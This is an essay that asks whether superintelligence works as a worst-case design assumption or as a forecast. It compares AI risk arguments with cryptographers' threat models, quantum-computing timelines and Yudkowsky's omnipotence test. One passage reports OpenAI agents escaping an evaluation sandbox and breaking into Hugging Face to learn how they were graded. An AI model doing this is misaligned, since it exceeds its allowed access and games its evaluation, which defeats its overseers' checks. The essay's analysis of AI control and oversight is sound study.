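# Superintelligence as a worst-case design assumption rather than a prediction

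## The charge of omnipotence, the reply and the objection

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, or than humanity together, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on AI risk have made it central to their case. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with those of the people who built or use it, could take control from humanity or wipe it out. They usually describe it as having very broad powers, including the ability to out-plan any opponent and find the hole in any security system.

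Critics complain that a superintelligence resembles a god more than a piece of software, and that nobody can test claims about it. One reply comes from security engineering, where designers routinely plan for an attacker stronger than the one they expect. On this view, superintelligence is a worst-case design assumption, which designers adopt so that their design holds up if the assumption is true, without claiming anything about how likely it is. One objection to this reply is that the same powers later reappear in estimates of the probability of catastrophe, where they need evidence.

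### The charge

The bluntest recent version comes from the founders of Mechanize, an AI company. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, were answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science, and they mean something fairly definite by that. A belief in a flat Earth is false without being theological, they say, because it at least starts from observation. Yudkowsky and Soares, as they read them, build long theories about idealised, ultrapowerful beings that do not exist and support those theories with abstract reasoning and parables. (The three have a stake in the dispute: their essay opens by remarking that critics think their own work will destroy the world.)

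James O'Sullivan (2025) makes a political version of the charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He objects to technology leaders who present a "God-like" superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone else safe from it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor criticize the concept of superintelligence itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that anyone who presumes superintelligence will picture the control problem as building a "galaxy brain" and then keeping it in a box. They agree that this picture is terrifying, but they dispute the presumption, based on a distinction between capability and power.

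Capability is, roughly, what a system can do when someone sets it a task. Power, in their definition, is the ability to modify one's environment. Human power has grown without a leap in brainpower. Modern people differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. Measured by power, modern humans already look superintelligent beside pre-technological ones.

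Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the fear of losing control into two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising without limit, which leaves two options: keep capability from turning into power, or keep power from leading to loss of control. On their account, people who take the superintelligence view give up on the first option because they assume that a capable enough system will get whatever power it wants. These people focus instead on alignment, which means making an arbitrarily powerful system harmless by shaping its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment as a main defence and favour the first option. They want to use measures such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes that return a system to a safe state, and the security rule of giving each component only the access its task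 requires to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

A model that finds software flaws better than any human, but runs on a computer with no network connection and has no passwords to anything, is very capable but has very little power. The obvious objection is that such a model could use its capability to gain power, since it may find a flaw in its own enclosure. Something similar happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to learn how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI had not applied them adequately. If they are right, the incident does not undermine their case for limiting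 power, but it does count against assuming that developers will put the limits in place unprompted. They admit they were too confident about that.

The charge has two parts, and either could be true without the other. Barnett and his co-authors say that nobody can test the claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that using the word "superintelligence" means assuming, without argument, that a very able system would also be very powerful.

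### The reply, and where it stops

Defenders of the reply hold that the vast powers belong to a threat model, a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, which designers use to judge a design. A designer can adopt a threat model without predicting whether the attacker will come. The model helps designers identify designs that are safe only if someone has guessed the attacker's limits correctly.

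Security engineers distinguish an adversary from a source of random faults. An adversary searches for weaknesses in a defence and uses any it finds. Wind and rust don't seek out a bridge's weakest bolt, so its builders need only find a design that withstands ordinary loads. Defending against an adversary is harder because the design must withstand every attack the adversary could make. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* applies this thinking to AI, but adds that an AI that turns out as intended would not be an adversary.

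The reply predates the latest round of criticism, so it is hard to dismiss as an excuse made up afterwards. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page from 2016, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the AI would then do harm, they should treat that as a bug. He does not predict such a sudden jump in power and allows that it might seem improbable, but he holds that designers should not let safety depend on it not happening.

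The reply seems sound as a defence of that page, but it covers much less than the whole literature, because writers on AI risk also make predictions. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes a prediction that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made at a summit in 2026: "We are going to make entities far more powerful than human beings." The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also a claim about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. The comparison with locksmiths who plan for clever burglars doesn't defend either claim.

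People who raise the objection to this reply accept that designers may assume whatever attacker they find useful. They criticize later treating that assumption as a probable outcome, so that "suppose the AI could defeat every safeguard" becomes "the AI will probably defeat every safeguard" with no new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related but broader complaint. They doubt that anyone has good grounds for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, however the estimate was reached. *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays, gives their 2024 piece on the subject the subtitle "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". The objection to the reply is narrower, and a person could accept it while believing that other evidence justifies a high estimate.

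### Three questions

The two sides often talk past each other because they don't separate the questions of what we should design for, what we should expect, and what we should do now.

A bank vault illustrates the differences. Suppose its designer assumes an attack by four experienced thieves who have drills and cutting torches, have studied drawings of the door, and can work undisturbed for a whole weekend. The designer can work out the thickness of the steel and the type of lock from that description. It doesn't include an estimate of how often such crews rob banks, and the designer may never have heard of one.

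To know what to expect, the bank needs other evidence, such as police records or its insurers' experience. Suppose this evidence suggests a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a crew of this kind will attack this branch, and tests of the door suggest a one-in-twenty chance that the crew would get in if it tried. The one in twenty is a conditional risk: the chance of harm given that certain premises hold. The overall risk from such crews is the product of the two numbers, or one in 20,000 a year. If the same vault were in a city where a crew attacks once every ten years on average, the overall risk would be about one in 200 a year, but the designer's assumption and the conditional risk would be the same.

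What the bank should do now depends not only on the odds of an attack but also on things such as how much cash it holds and what the vault costs. A branch that keeps little money overnight might sensibly buy a cheap safe and some insurance, while agreeing that a proper vault should withstand the four thieves. Another branch might buy the vault even though it thinks an attack is very unlikely, because a single loss would ruin it.

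The questions do influence one another. A designer choosing which attacker to plan for considers what protection is possible at a tolerable price, which is why no high-street bank plans for artillery. The mistake is to treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. A customer makes it by concluding from the massive door that the town must be full of master thieves, and a manager makes it by ordering a thinner door solely because nobody has tried to break through the old one.

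People who work on AI safety make similar mistakes. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, including a cryptographer's version of the reply, and admits that he had been confusing two of them until shortly before he wrote. He also relays Mary Phuong's suggestion to separate when to believe that things will go badly from when to concentrate effort on the cases where they do. This is close to the distinction between expecting the worst and designing for it. Deciding what to do now is a separate question, because it involves drawbacks and alternatives that neither a forecast nor a threat model includes.

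Yudkowsky's omnipotence test concerns what to design for. Barnett and his co-authors criticise a prediction about what to expect, so the test is no defence against them. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place because they present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Their point about capability and power also applies to design. A designer who assumes that an AI has unlimited power has no reason to work on limiting that power, since the assumption implies that every limit fails. If limits would in fact work, the designer has neglected a useful defence. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore concede that superintelligence is only a design assumption and still say that it is a poor one.

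### What evidence can and cannot refute

"Suppose four skilled thieves attack the vault" is a supposition, so no event can show it to be false. Neither forty years without a robbery nor a robbery by three thieves would refute it. This would be a serious defect in a prediction, but it is harmless in a design assumption, because the designer uses the premise to generate requirements and not to make a claim about thieves.

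The assumption can still be criticized. It may describe the wrong attacker, if the real danger is a manager who can be bribed, or it may be so severe that no door could meet it at any price. And once the designer claims that the finished door will hold for a weekend against such a crew, the bank can test that claim by hiring people with drills and torches to try to break in.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and later events can support it or count against it. This makes forecasts useful, because a prediction compatible with every future gives nobody a reason to prepare for one over another. In *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They concede that the wording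 needs care, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience, but a suitable contest could still show either prediction to be wrong.

In a keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan put an explicit limit on the larger forecast. He said the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity intervenes, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This condition weakens the forecast but gives listeners something to watch for. Two months later, after the Hugging Face break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They also claimed that events had supported their expectation of gradual change, because agents' misbehaviour had become public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and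 bad at covering their tracks. One may doubt how much that proves, but the forecast was tested against evidence, and some of the evidence counted against it.

Evidence can also bear on probabilities, though less directly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. They class catastrophic misalignment with it as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further observation or research could help to establish whether it is. This is hard to reconcile with the charge from Mechanize's founders. If research can show whether the assumptions behind the catastrophe hold for the systems that companies are building, then the claim is testable after all, and the complaint should be that its advocates have tested it too little.

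Barnett and colleagues allow for this. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof, and ask instead that the theory behind the forecast also make predictions about earlier and weaker systems. That is fair, but two people who both expect AI agents to grow steadily more capable, and who disagree only about whether the last stage is fatal, may predict the same things for every earlier stage. Early evidence will then not show which of them is right, and the pessimist's forecast is no less testable than the optimist's.

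A person can hold both a threat model and a forecast about the same AI, as Yudkowsky does, but the forecast needs its own support. Someone who says "it is only a threat model" when asked for evidence, and "it will almost certainly kill us" when asked why governments should act, is using the threat model's exemption from needing evidence to protect the forecast.

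## How cryptographers choose the attacker they design against

Defenders of the reply borrow their method from cryptography, where people have argued for well over a century about which attacker to plan for. The reply works only if the cryptographer's attacker is purely an assumption and not partly a prediction. This is mostly the case, but two of the field's best-known texts mix assumption with prediction. Modern cryptographers also make predictions openly, based on separate evidence.

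### The enemy knows the system

In the early 1880s the French army encrypted messages with a code dictionary, which listed numbers or groups of letters that stood for words and phrases. Anyone who got hold of a copy could read the traffic. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, wanted the army to give it up. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for a military cipher. The one that became the most famous rule in the field is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without doing harm. By "the system" he meant the tables, dictionaries and devices. The correspondents would still share a secret key, but it would be short enough to memorise and they could change it whenever they liked.

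His reason was that if too many people carried a system that depended on secrecy, any engagement in which one of them fought could give it away. He wrote that nobody had to conjure up "imaginary phantoms" or doubt the honesty of junior staff to see this danger. He knew of a similar case from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. The assumption that the enemy has the system therefore began as something close to a forecast, based on what happens to books and machines in wartime.

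Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that Kerckhoffs's contemporaries disputed the first three of his six requirements, and that these have lasted much better than the other three, which dealt with things like telegraphs and portability. One dispute, which comes up again later with quantum computers, was over how long a cipher must protect its secrets, which partly determines how strong it must be. Some respected judges held that an army's cipher need only survive for three or four hours, because field orders are out of date by then. Kerckhoffs disagreed. A besieged commander writing to the army coming to relieve him may need the secret to last much longer than a day, and an enemy who works out the key from one message can instantly read every later message in the same key.

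According to *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the modern version of the rule is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. They may still keep the rest private, but they can't count on it staying private.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the rule a mathematical premise. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumes an enemy who knows the whole family of ciphers in use and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Cryptographers often shorten this to "the enemy knows the system" and call it Shannon's maxim.

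Claude Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the cipher system in use, first because this makes the problem mathematically tractable. He then considered the objection that codebreakers often don't know the system, and answered partly that the assumption is weaker than it looks. A codebreaker who can't tell which of three types of cipher the sender used can give each type a probability and treat the choice among them as part of the unknown key. Shannon also defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because people must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually.

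Shannon called the assumption both safe and realistic. The reply depends on its being safe, meaning that the designer loses no security if the enemy turns out to know less. "Realistic in the long run" is a forecast, though a vague one with no date or number. Anyone who cites Shannon to show that cryptographers don't care whether their assumptions are true is leaving out half of his sentence. But his forecast concerns only what the enemy will come to know. He didn't infer from it that the enemy will read the messages, which a good enough cipher would prevent. The objection to the reply is about that kind of inference.

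### Limits on labour, none on ingenuity

Shannon also had to decide how much work the enemy could do, and he considered both limited and unlimited amounts. He first gave the enemy unlimited time and manpower. He called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting an encrypted message leaves even this enemy with exactly the same beliefs about its contents as she had before. He proved that perfect secrecy is possible, but it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Long messages therefore need long keys, which somebody has to deliver in secret beforehand.

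For less demanding ciphers, he instead measured security by the hours of work the enemy would need. He wrote that the designer's task is to "maximize the minimum amount of work the enemy must do" to break the cipher. This is a form of minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The designer looks for the easiest attack on each cipher, then picks the cipher whose easiest attack is hardest. Breaking the cipher only has to take long enough for the information to become obsolete.

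One of his examples shows why the designer has to consider every method of attack and not just the obvious one. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. People can solve these ciphers with a pencil, even though he calculated that a machine trying one key every microsecond would need about three trillion years to reach the right one. (He started from half the true number of keys, so the answer should be nearer six trillion.) About 30 letters of English are enough to determine the solution, and a codebreaker can find it one letter at a time because some letters are much more common than others. Each correct guess rules out a huge number of keys. If every test could halve the number of keys remaining, 88 tests would be enough.

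A designer who pictured an enemy with a fast machine but no imagination would have thought this cipher safe. Shannon believed many real systems had failed this way, because their designers made them resist all the known methods and codebreakers then came up with new ones. He suggested, as one remedy, building a cipher that nobody could break without also solving some problem known to be laborious. The designer could then set a minimum on the work the enemy would have to do, without guessing how clever the enemy was.

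### The chosen-ciphertext game

Cryptographers now write the attacker's powers down as the rules of a game. An important example concerns public-key encryption, in which Bob publishes one key that anybody can use to encrypt a message to him, and keeps a second, private key for decrypting. Security engineers often think of the encrypted message, or ciphertext, as a secure envelope that only Bob can open. Shoup (1998), in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, asked what an encryption scheme would have to do to deserve the comparison, and explained the accepted answer in plain language. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, stated the same game formally. An attacker plays against a referee who runs the scheme:

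1. The referee generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts she likes, and the referee decrypts them for her.
3. She writes two messages of the same length.
4. The referee secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it and gives her the result, known as the challenge.
5. She can ask for more decryptions, of anything except the challenge itself.
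6. She guesses which of her two messages the referee encrypted.

The referee withholds the private key, the result of the coin toss and the decryption of the challenge. The other rules favor the attacker, and plain RSA, the original form of the RSA public-key scheme, is insecure under these rules. Bob's public key in RSA consists of two numbers, n and e, where n is the product of two large primes. To encrypt a message, the sender turns it into a number m, raises m to the power e, and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who could find the two primes could decrypt the message, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer.

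Suppose the attacker's two messages are "buy IBM" and "sell IBM", as in an example of Shoup's. Plain RSA always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so she encrypts both orders herself and sees which one matches the challenge. Mixing random digits into the message would stop that. But against plain RSA she also has a more general attack, using step 5. She picks a number x, multiplies the challenge by xᵉ and submits the product. It is a different ciphertext from the challenge, so the referee decrypts it for her and the answer is x times the original message. She divides by x. (All of this arithmetic uses remainders after division by n, but the trick works in the same way.)

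The attacker's computing time does have a limit. Bellare and colleagues consider attackers who run in polynomial time, meaning that their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k, a number that sets the scheme's level of security and usually determines the length of its keys. Without a limit, an attacker could break any public-key scheme by working out Bob's private key from his public one. Polynomial time is a theoretical standard for what is practical, and Shoup warns that it has little relevance to real-world practicality, so engineers have to choose key lengths by estimating how much computation particular attacks would take.

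The definition sets no such limit on the attacker's ingenuity. It covers every polynomial-time program, including ones nobody has thought of yet. This is probably the closest cryptographers come to planning for an opponent much cleverer than themselves, though they still strictly limit the opponent's computing power and access.

Guessing at random gives the attacker a one-in-two chance of being right, so cryptographers measure how much better she does than that:

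advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin has an advantage of 0, one who is always right has an advantage of 1, and one who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02. *CS 346*, an introductory cryptography course at the University of Texas, teaches another form of the measure, the difference between two probabilities. Suppose the attacker says "the second message" 60% of the time when the referee encrypted the second message, and 58% of the time when the referee encrypted the first. The difference is 0.02. She is right 60% of the time when the second message was encrypted and 42% of the time when the first was, which averages 51%, so the formula also gives 0.02.

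A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as k increases, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on for every power of k. To show that a scheme meets this standard, cryptographers use the kind of argument Shannon suggested. They prove that any attacker who could win the game could be used to efficiently solve some well-studied mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. If that problem is hard, no such attacker exists.

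The advantage is a probability conditional on an attacker already playing the game with all the listed powers. The definition does not cover how many such attackers there are or whether Bob will ever meet one.

Bellare and colleagues admit that the game looks artificial if taken too literally, since it is hard to see how an attacker could decrypt anything she likes except the one message she cares about. They reply that something similar happens when people use encryption to agree on session keys, and that the definition is meant for general-purpose tools, which other people will build into protocols the designer has never seen. Shoup grants that the standard might seem like overkill. He argues that the right definition of security should capture people's intuitions, rule out all known attacks, come out the same when stated in several natural ways and, above all, be useful for proving that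 larger systems are secure. His criteria do not include how often real attackers have the powers that the definition gives them.

### Why a strong attacker covers the weaker ones

Most real attackers can do much less than the player in this game, and many can only eavesdrop. The course page *Formal Models for Cryptography* argues that designing against the stronger player still makes sense because a system secure against her is certainly secure against a more limited one.

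Suppose an eavesdropper, who gets no decryptions, could tell the two messages apart with an advantage of 0.02. If she plays the full game and makes no requests in steps 2 and 5, her advantage is still 0.02. This proves that if nobody in the full game can get more than a negligible advantage, no eavesdropper can either. The same argument applies to an attacker who gets ten decryptions, or who only learns whether a ciphertext is valid. Any attacker with only some of the listed powers can play the full game and leave the other powers unused, so the designer doesn't need to predict which attacker will turn up.

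The proof doesn't cover attackers who have powers that aren't on the list, or whose goal differs from the one in the game. For example, even the strongest possible result about the game doesn't protect against a thief who copies the private key from Bob's computer.

A scheme that keeps messages private from one attacker can still fail against another who has fewer powers but wants to tamper with messages instead of reading them. Bellare and colleagues give an example. They start with a scheme that keeps messages private from an attacker who can get decryptions only before she sees the challenge ciphertext. Then they change it so that each ciphertext has two halves. The first half encrypts the message, and the second encrypts the message with every bit flipped. The recipient decrypts only the first half. They prove that the new scheme keeps messages just as private from this attacker. Yet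 someone with no access to decryptions can swap the two halves, and the recipient will read the message with every bit flipped.

Allowing decryptions after the challenge removes the gap. The attacker can then swap the halves of the challenge, submit the result as a new ciphertext and learn the message from the answer, so the altered scheme is insecure in this game. Bellare and colleagues prove that any scheme that is secure in the full game also resists tampering and meets all five of the other standards they compare. They take this as support for treating the full game as the right version. So designers sometimes give the attacker an extra power because security against it rules out several kinds of failure at once.

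### A theoretical weakness that became practical

According to Shoup, people who thought the game was overkill objected mainly that such attacks would be too hard to carry out and that protecting against them would take too many resources. In 1998, an attack on SSL, the protocol that secured web connections, greatly weakened the first objection.

Browsers and servers using SSL relied on RSA with a standard message format called PKCS #1. Before encrypting a message, the sender packed it into a block consisting of the fixed bytes 0 and 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte, and then the message. If a server decrypted a ciphertext and found the wrong format, it sent back an error alert. Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard*, showed how an attacker could use those alerts to decrypt someone else's message.

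The attacker records the ciphertext she wants to read. As in the attack on plain RSA, she multiplies it by sᵉ, for a number s she chooses, and sends the product to the server, which decrypts it to s times the hidden message. Usually the result is gibberish and the server returns an error. Occasionally it has the right format by chance, and the server continues to the next step. The attacker then knows that the result begins with the bytes 0 and 2. If n is k bytes long and B is 2 to the power 8(k − 2), this means that s times the message leaves a remainder between 2B and 3B when divided by n, which rules out most of the values the message could have had. She uses the remaining values to choose the next s, and in the last stage each success cuts the range roughly in half, until only one value is left.

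In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, Bleichenbacher needed between 300,000 and two million ciphertexts to recover a message. He used his own simulated server, but Hal Finney checked the alerts from three real SSL servers and found that two of them leaked information.

Bleichenbacher remarked that people had often considered a chosen-ciphertext weakness to be "only a theoretical weakness", because the textbook attacker has a device that returns complete decryptions. Nobody would give a real attacker such a device, but she needed only a yes or no for each ciphertext, and ordinary servers gave that answer to anyone who connected. The textbook attacker can do everything she could and more, so a scheme secure against the textbook attacker would have resisted her too, even if its designers had never thought about error alerts.

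Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published an improved format for RSA in 1994. Version 2 of PKCS #1 used it and was not vulnerable to the attack, although the argument for the format's security had a gap. Shoup thought the industry should probably have switched long before. He also noted that small changes to SSL would have blocked the attack, but that engineers would have made them only if they had already suspected the weakness.

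The complaint about inefficiency had more merit. In 1991 three researchers published a scheme with a proof of security in the full game, but by Shoup's rough calculation it would have produced gigabytes of ciphertext for a single short message, which made it impractical. By 1998 Shoup and Ronald Cramer had designed one that needed only about twice the resources of ElGamal, a comparable ordinary scheme. (Shoup was therefore promoting his own invention, though his arguments don't depend on it.) The stronger standard became reasonable because meeting it now took far fewer resources, which did not require anyone to revise their estimate of the likely attackers.

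Bleichenbacher showed that people had been wrong to dismiss one of the powers an attacker might have. That is some reason for caution about dismissing others, but it doesn't show that attackers will eventually gain most of the powers in cryptographers' threat models. Cryptographers are more likely to remember theoretical attacks that became practical than those that never did, so it would be a mistake to infer too much from one episode.

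The history of SHA-1 is similar but slower. SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. Digital signatures depend on such fingerprints, so it should be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. Searching at random takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, some two thousand times fewer, but they did not produce a collision. Researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published one in 2017 as two PDF files.

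In 2005, twelve years before the public demonstration, Wang and her colleagues showed on paper that SHA-1 was weaker than it should have been, without giving the attacker any exotic new power. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, didn't wait for the demonstration before telling agencies to stop creating signatures with SHA-1 by the end of 2013. Although the 2005 result was arguably not an emergency, a user who insisted on seeing two colliding files before acting would have had no time left to replace the function.

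### Designing for a quantum computer and forecasting its arrival

The best example of cryptographers doing both jobs is their work on quantum computers. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. For a few kinds of problem, this allows shortcuts that ordinary computers can't use. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that factoring is one of those problems, so a large enough quantum computer would break RSA.

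Nobody had built a large, reliable quantum computer when NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024. The designers of these schemes assume that the attacker has one and look for mathematical problems that the attacker still couldn't solve. They don't need to believe that anyone will build the machine by 2035, or ever. The standards are therefore at most weak evidence of what NIST's advisers think possible, and they don't prove that the machine is coming.

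Deciding when to replace RSA is different because it requires some view about dates. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the decision to three quantities. X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the switch to new encryption will take, and Z is the number of years until somebody has a quantum computer that can break the old encryption. If X + Y is greater than Z, there is a problem, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when the machine arrives.

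Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years and needs eight years to change its systems, and that the machine is 20 years away. Then X + Y is 33, well above 20. Records the hospital sends under the old encryption in year eight should stay secret until year 33, but an attacker who has stored them can read them from year 20. Even a record sent today would be exposed for the last five of its 25 years. The hospital could protect today's records only by switching at once, but the switch takes eight years.

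A shop that encrypts sale details that stop mattering after a week has an X of almost zero. If it also needs eight years to switch, it can wait about twelve years before it starts. Both organisations accept the same design for the new encryption and the same date for the machine, but they should start switching at different times because their data must stay secret for different lengths of time. The old dispute about whether a military cipher need only hold out for a few hours raised the same issue over shorter periods.

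Z is the uncertain quantity, and people in the field forecast it as they would any other future event. In 2015 Mosca put the chance that someone would break RSA with a 2,048-bit key, a common size, at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. If no one has broken it by the end of 2026, that will be only slight evidence against his forecast, because he gave that outcome a six-in-seven chance. If no one has broken it by the end of 2031, the evidence will be stronger.

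Mosca and Marco Piani also run a regular survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation. On average, the 32 experts in the 2024 edition gave a 19% to 34% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a day would exist in ten years' time. The average is a range because the experts chose ranges of probability, which Mosca and Piani could read cautiously or boldly. On those figures, an organisation for which X + Y is ten years would have roughly a one-in-five to one-in-three chance of exposing some of its data if it started switching immediately, and a higher chance if it waited.

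Estimates of Z depend partly on how large a quantum computer the attacker needs. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that 20 million noisy qubits would be enough. Noisy qubits make errors, so the machine has to use many of them together to store one reliable unit of information, called a logical qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to less than one million noisy qubits, with a running time of less than a week instead of eight hours.

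He kept the 2019 hardware assumptions, so the twentyfold reduction does not depend on better machines. The qubits sit in a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, each operation fails one time in a thousand, a cycle of error correction takes one microsecond, and the control system reacts in ten microseconds. Part of the reduction came from packing idle logical qubits into less space, and part from a more compact way of preparing the special quantum states that some operations need. Another part came from changing the arithmetic. The algorithm calculates remainders for thousands of small primes, which fit into small groups of qubits, instead of calculating with one enormous number, and it keeps only an approximation of the final result.

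According to Gidney, people widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number would take at least n logical qubits, because arithmetic on n-bit numbers seemed to need an n-qubit register. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to do it with little more than n/2. Their method needed about two trillion basic operations of the main type, compared with three billion in the 2019 design. Part of Gidney's contribution was to cut the two trillion by a factor of more than a hundred. Anyone who had treated n qubits as the minimum an attacker would need would have been relying on an unproved assumption.

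According to the estimate, anyone who has a machine with these properties can break RSA-2048 in less than a week. It doesn't predict when such a machine will exist, which also requires a forecast of how quickly engineers will improve quantum hardware. That forecast can matter a great deal. If the number of usable qubits doubled every two years, to take an illustrative rate, a twentyfold reduction in the number needed would equal a little over four doublings and bring the machine forward by between eight and nine years. The experts in the 2024 survey answered before Gidney published his estimate, so their figures don't take it into account.

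By contrast, very little changed for the designers of post-quantum schemes. They had already assumed that the attacker could run Shor's algorithm on numbers of this size, so it made no difference to them whether she needed 20 million qubits or one million. The paper matters to whoever sets the timetable for the transition, and Gidney presents it as information for planning.

Governments have begun to set timetables. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed discouraging the use of RSA-2048 after 2030 and ruling out RSA after 2035. In March 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to identify what they need to replace by 2028, make the most important replacements by 2031 and finish the rest by 2035. These dates partly reflect how long large organisations take to find and replace old encryption, which is Mosca's Y, and they are not predictions that a quantum computer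 that can break RSA will arrive the year after. An organisation with unusually long-lived secrets has reason to move before the official date, even if it thinks the computer will probably be late.

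## How the method is applied to superintelligent AI

Yudkowsky's omnipotence test drops even the limits that cryptographers place on their attacker's computing time and access. To pass, an AI would have to be safe even if it knew everything and could do anything.

### The omnipotence test

A program that schedules deliveries, with the sole aim of making them faster, finds shorter routes with its present powers. If it could bring about any outcome, it would clear everyone else off the roads, so it fails the test. It will probably never control the roads, but that means other drivers are safe only because the program is weak. Yudkowsky asks why anybody would write such a program when they could write a different one.

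An AI passes if it either stays aligned or fails safely, so it can pass without being fit to run the world. Yudkowsky accepts that perhaps no design could make good use of unlimited power, and says the AI should at least be able to notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself. He also recommends that the AI choose only among kinds of plans its users have already approved. The delivery program would then not close roads, however powerful it became, because nobody had approved closing them. If its owner relied on a list of forbidden plans instead, the owner would have to think of road closures in advance.

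Yudkowsky compares a design that fails the test to a faulty rocket. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash the rocket's code and make its engines explode, its engineers would fix the code, even if they expected no such alignment for a century. The flaw shows that the code handles some general case wrongly, and the engineers can't be sure what other situations that case includes. *AI safety mindset* gives a similar example about a space probe. It concedes that fixing such unlikely failures might be a poor use of resources for a word processor, whose makers can wait for customers to complain. The strict standard applies to systems whose first failure could be a disaster.

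Yudkowsky concludes that guesses about an AI's limits should not be "load-bearing", meaning that safety should not depend on them. Programmers who watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and keep a pause button within reach are safe only if they can react faster than the gains come. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect any new capability and wait for someone to approve its use. If that works, it makes no difference whether the gain took a year or a millisecond. He is cautious because he thinks designers will find it hard to be extremely confident about the limits of an advanced AI's abilities.

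A critic in the comments under the test, probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (another participant calls him Paul), doubted that this settles what to work on. He asked whether an AI system made of many parts must be safe even if one part became all-knowing while the others did not. He thought this would be desirable but ambitious, and he didn't expect huge gaps in power to open up unnoticed. He therefore thought that whether to design for such gaps depends on how plausible they are, which is an empirical question. Nor was he persuaded that a design which fails at some enormous gap can't be trusted at a smaller one, since engineers may be able to say fairly precisely how small a gap is safe.

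A defender of the test answered that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or shut down. He asked what mechanism would otherwise keep the system safe. Someone else pointed out that the critic had only called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

The critic seems right that likelihood matters once a precaution takes effort that could go elsewhere. A comment under *AI safety mindset* makes the same point about research priorities. Some proposals for controlling AI would fail for mundane reasons, such as making AI a hundred times as expensive to run. The commenter says that researchers who work on exotic weaknesses instead of these problems need to argue that the exotic failure is much more likely, easier to fix, or certain to be fatal if nobody deals with it. A designer can use the omnipotence test to identify a flaw, but not to decide whether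 to fix it first.

### Removing the assumption, then the opponent

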